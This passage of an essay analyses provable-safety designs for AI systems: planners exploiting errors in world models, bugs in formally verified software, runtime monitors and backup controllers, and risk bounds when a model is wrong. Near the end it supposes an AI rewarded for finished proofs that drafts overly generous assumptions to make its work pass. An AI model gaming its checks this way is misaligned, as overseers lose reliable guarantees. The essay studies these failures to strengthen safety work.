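The formula also leaves the word "harmed" undefined. Missed doses are easy to count, but lost trust in a health service is not. Instead of defining harm, Dalrymple and Ammann both propose that the people affected should deliberate over acceptable risks, with software that helps them express what they want and shows them the edge cases. This is reasonable for a warehouse or a grid, where engineers already work to agreed safety limits, but much weaker for a policy that affects a whole society, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

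### Plans that exploit errors in the model

A planner that optimises against a model may seek out situations that the model gets wrong and that the system might otherwise never enter. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this happen in *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of a video game, then moved it to the real game. In one setting, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the imitation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random. In the imitation, agents could find ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever forming a fireball.

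A planner can exploit a mistake in its model without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a warehouse model leaves out expiry dates. The computed risk of running out falls with every extra pallet, so the optimiser recommends an enormous stock, and the certificate is correct for the model. In reality, much of the stock expires before anyone can use it. A synthesised robot controller that makes an environment assumption fail also satisfies its specification without doing the intended task, but it causes that failure through its own actions, while the warehouse policy benefits from a mistake already in the model.

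Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the imitation more random. With the best setting they tried, the agent survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. This supports the reply that models should include uncertainty, since a plan that relies on one precise error tends to fail when the model varies. A proof over a range of models is stronger still, because the policy must be safe in all of them. But a planner can still exploit an omission that all the models share, and a more capable planner is more likely to find it. Safety researchers can look for such exploits before deployment by asking why a policy scores much better than existing practice.

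### From proofs about software to physical systems

A proof about a program concerns the symbols that make up the program. Dickson's main point is that physical systems lack this close match. Proving something about a pump or a cell requires a description of its parts and their present condition, which comes from measurements that can be wrong or out of date. Somebody also has to inspect the pump to establish that it is the one the proof describes. Ammann raises a similar concern about certificates passed between organisations, because the recipient needs good reason to believe that a certificate refers to the system in question.

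Even verified software depends on assumptions about its surroundings. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three formally verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results.

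| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the communication protocols, which the proofs covered. The bugs were in parts that the proofs relied on but did not cover. In Verdi, for example, a crash while a server was replacing its saved data could destroy that data, because the proof assumed that unverified code would store it safely. Fonseca's team then built a testing tool for these parts that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

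Verified software can nevertheless be much harder to attack. Ammann cites HACMS, a DARPA programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained expert attacks on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. But the proofs covered only software, so they did not establish whether the helicopter would fly safely in a storm.

### Monitors and safe fallbacks

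If no model is entirely right, the system needs a way to detect when its model is wrong. Dalrymple proposes monitoring the assumptions that a safety proof relies on. Seshia and colleagues suggest that designers look for the weakest assumptions about the environment that still support the guarantee, and express them in a form that sensors can check during operation.

A monitor would detect a burnt-down factory within days, but some errors in the model take much longer to show. If the warehouse's stock rises with probability 0.60 instead of 2/3, a month will bring about 18 rises instead of the predicted 20, which is within the ordinary variation of two or three. Over 300 days the numbers are about 180 and 200, with a typical variation of eight, so the monitor needs most of a year to flag a likely error.

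The other protection is a backup controller. In the design Dalrymple describes, the AI may take an action only if a verifier establishes in time that the backup could very probably still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already established that it can very probably bring the system to safety. A shield also blocks unsafe actions, but engineers usually compute it in advance, whereas this verifier works while the system runs.

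The warehouse's backup could be a second supplier that charges more but always delivers within five days. If patients never use more than one pallet a day, switching to this supplier when six pallets remain leaves at least one when the delivery arrives. This guarantee is more robust than the original proof because it doesn't depend on the figure of 2/3. However, a pandemic could break both of its assumptions at once by doubling demand and emptying the second supplier's shelves. Some policies have no fallback, such as releasing a gene-edited insect into the wild, which no controller can reverse.

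### A bound of 1 in a million when the model may be wrong

Suppose a proof shows that the risk of disaster is at most 1 in a million if the model is right, and the model has a probability of 1 in 100 of being wrong. "Wrong" here means wrong in a way that could invalidate the bound, since every model is wrong about something. Let *r* be the risk of disaster if the model is wrong. Then

total risk ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × *r*

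The proof gives no information about *r*, so the answer depends on other evidence.

| Risk if the model is wrong, *r* | Upper bound on total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Disaster is certain | about 1 in 100 |

Someone who knows nothing about *r* can conclude only that the total risk is at most 0.01000099, or about 1 in 100. The actual risk may be far lower, but this upper bound is about 10,000 times the figure in the proof, so anyone who quotes "1 in a million" without the condition is claiming much more than the proof shows.

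A stronger proof hardly helps, since reducing the proved risk to 1 in a billion only lowers the bound from 0.01000099 to 0.010000001. The measures proposed in the replies to the objections reduce the other term. Narrow domains and careful review make a wrong model less likely, and a good backup lowers *r*. Halving either the chance of a wrong model or *r* almost halves the bound.

The figure of 1 in 100 may be too low for a policy that a planner found by searching through millions, if reviewers estimated it from models of ordinary policies. The search favours policies that benefit from errors in the model. Sharing a model also links failures. If 1,000 warehouses rely on the same model, the chance that any of them ever runs out is at most 1 in 1,000 when the model is correct, but all of them may run out in the same month if it is wrong.

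### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs of this kind used to be very expensive. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, took around 20 person-years. AI systems can now write long proofs for a program to check. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presents ARIA's cybersecurity funding as a test of how far this approach can go, and whether it can secure critical, industrial-quality software fast enough to matter. If verification becomes cheap enough, it could become normal for software that nobody would have paid to verify before.

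Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the model or the specification more accurate. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search improves, and ARIA is funding tools that help people audit them. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. This advantage holds only while the specification stays fixed. An AI system that is rewarded for finished proofs and also drafts the assumptions could make its work easier by assuming too much.

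Faster proofs can still help indirectly when the model may be wrong. Engineers verify a system once, against one model, when a proof takes years, but if it takes an hour, they can repeat it every time the model changes or require the policy to pass against ten models built by ten independent teams. A policy that exploits an error in one model will probably fail against the others, unless all ten teams made the same error, such as leaving out that medicines expire.
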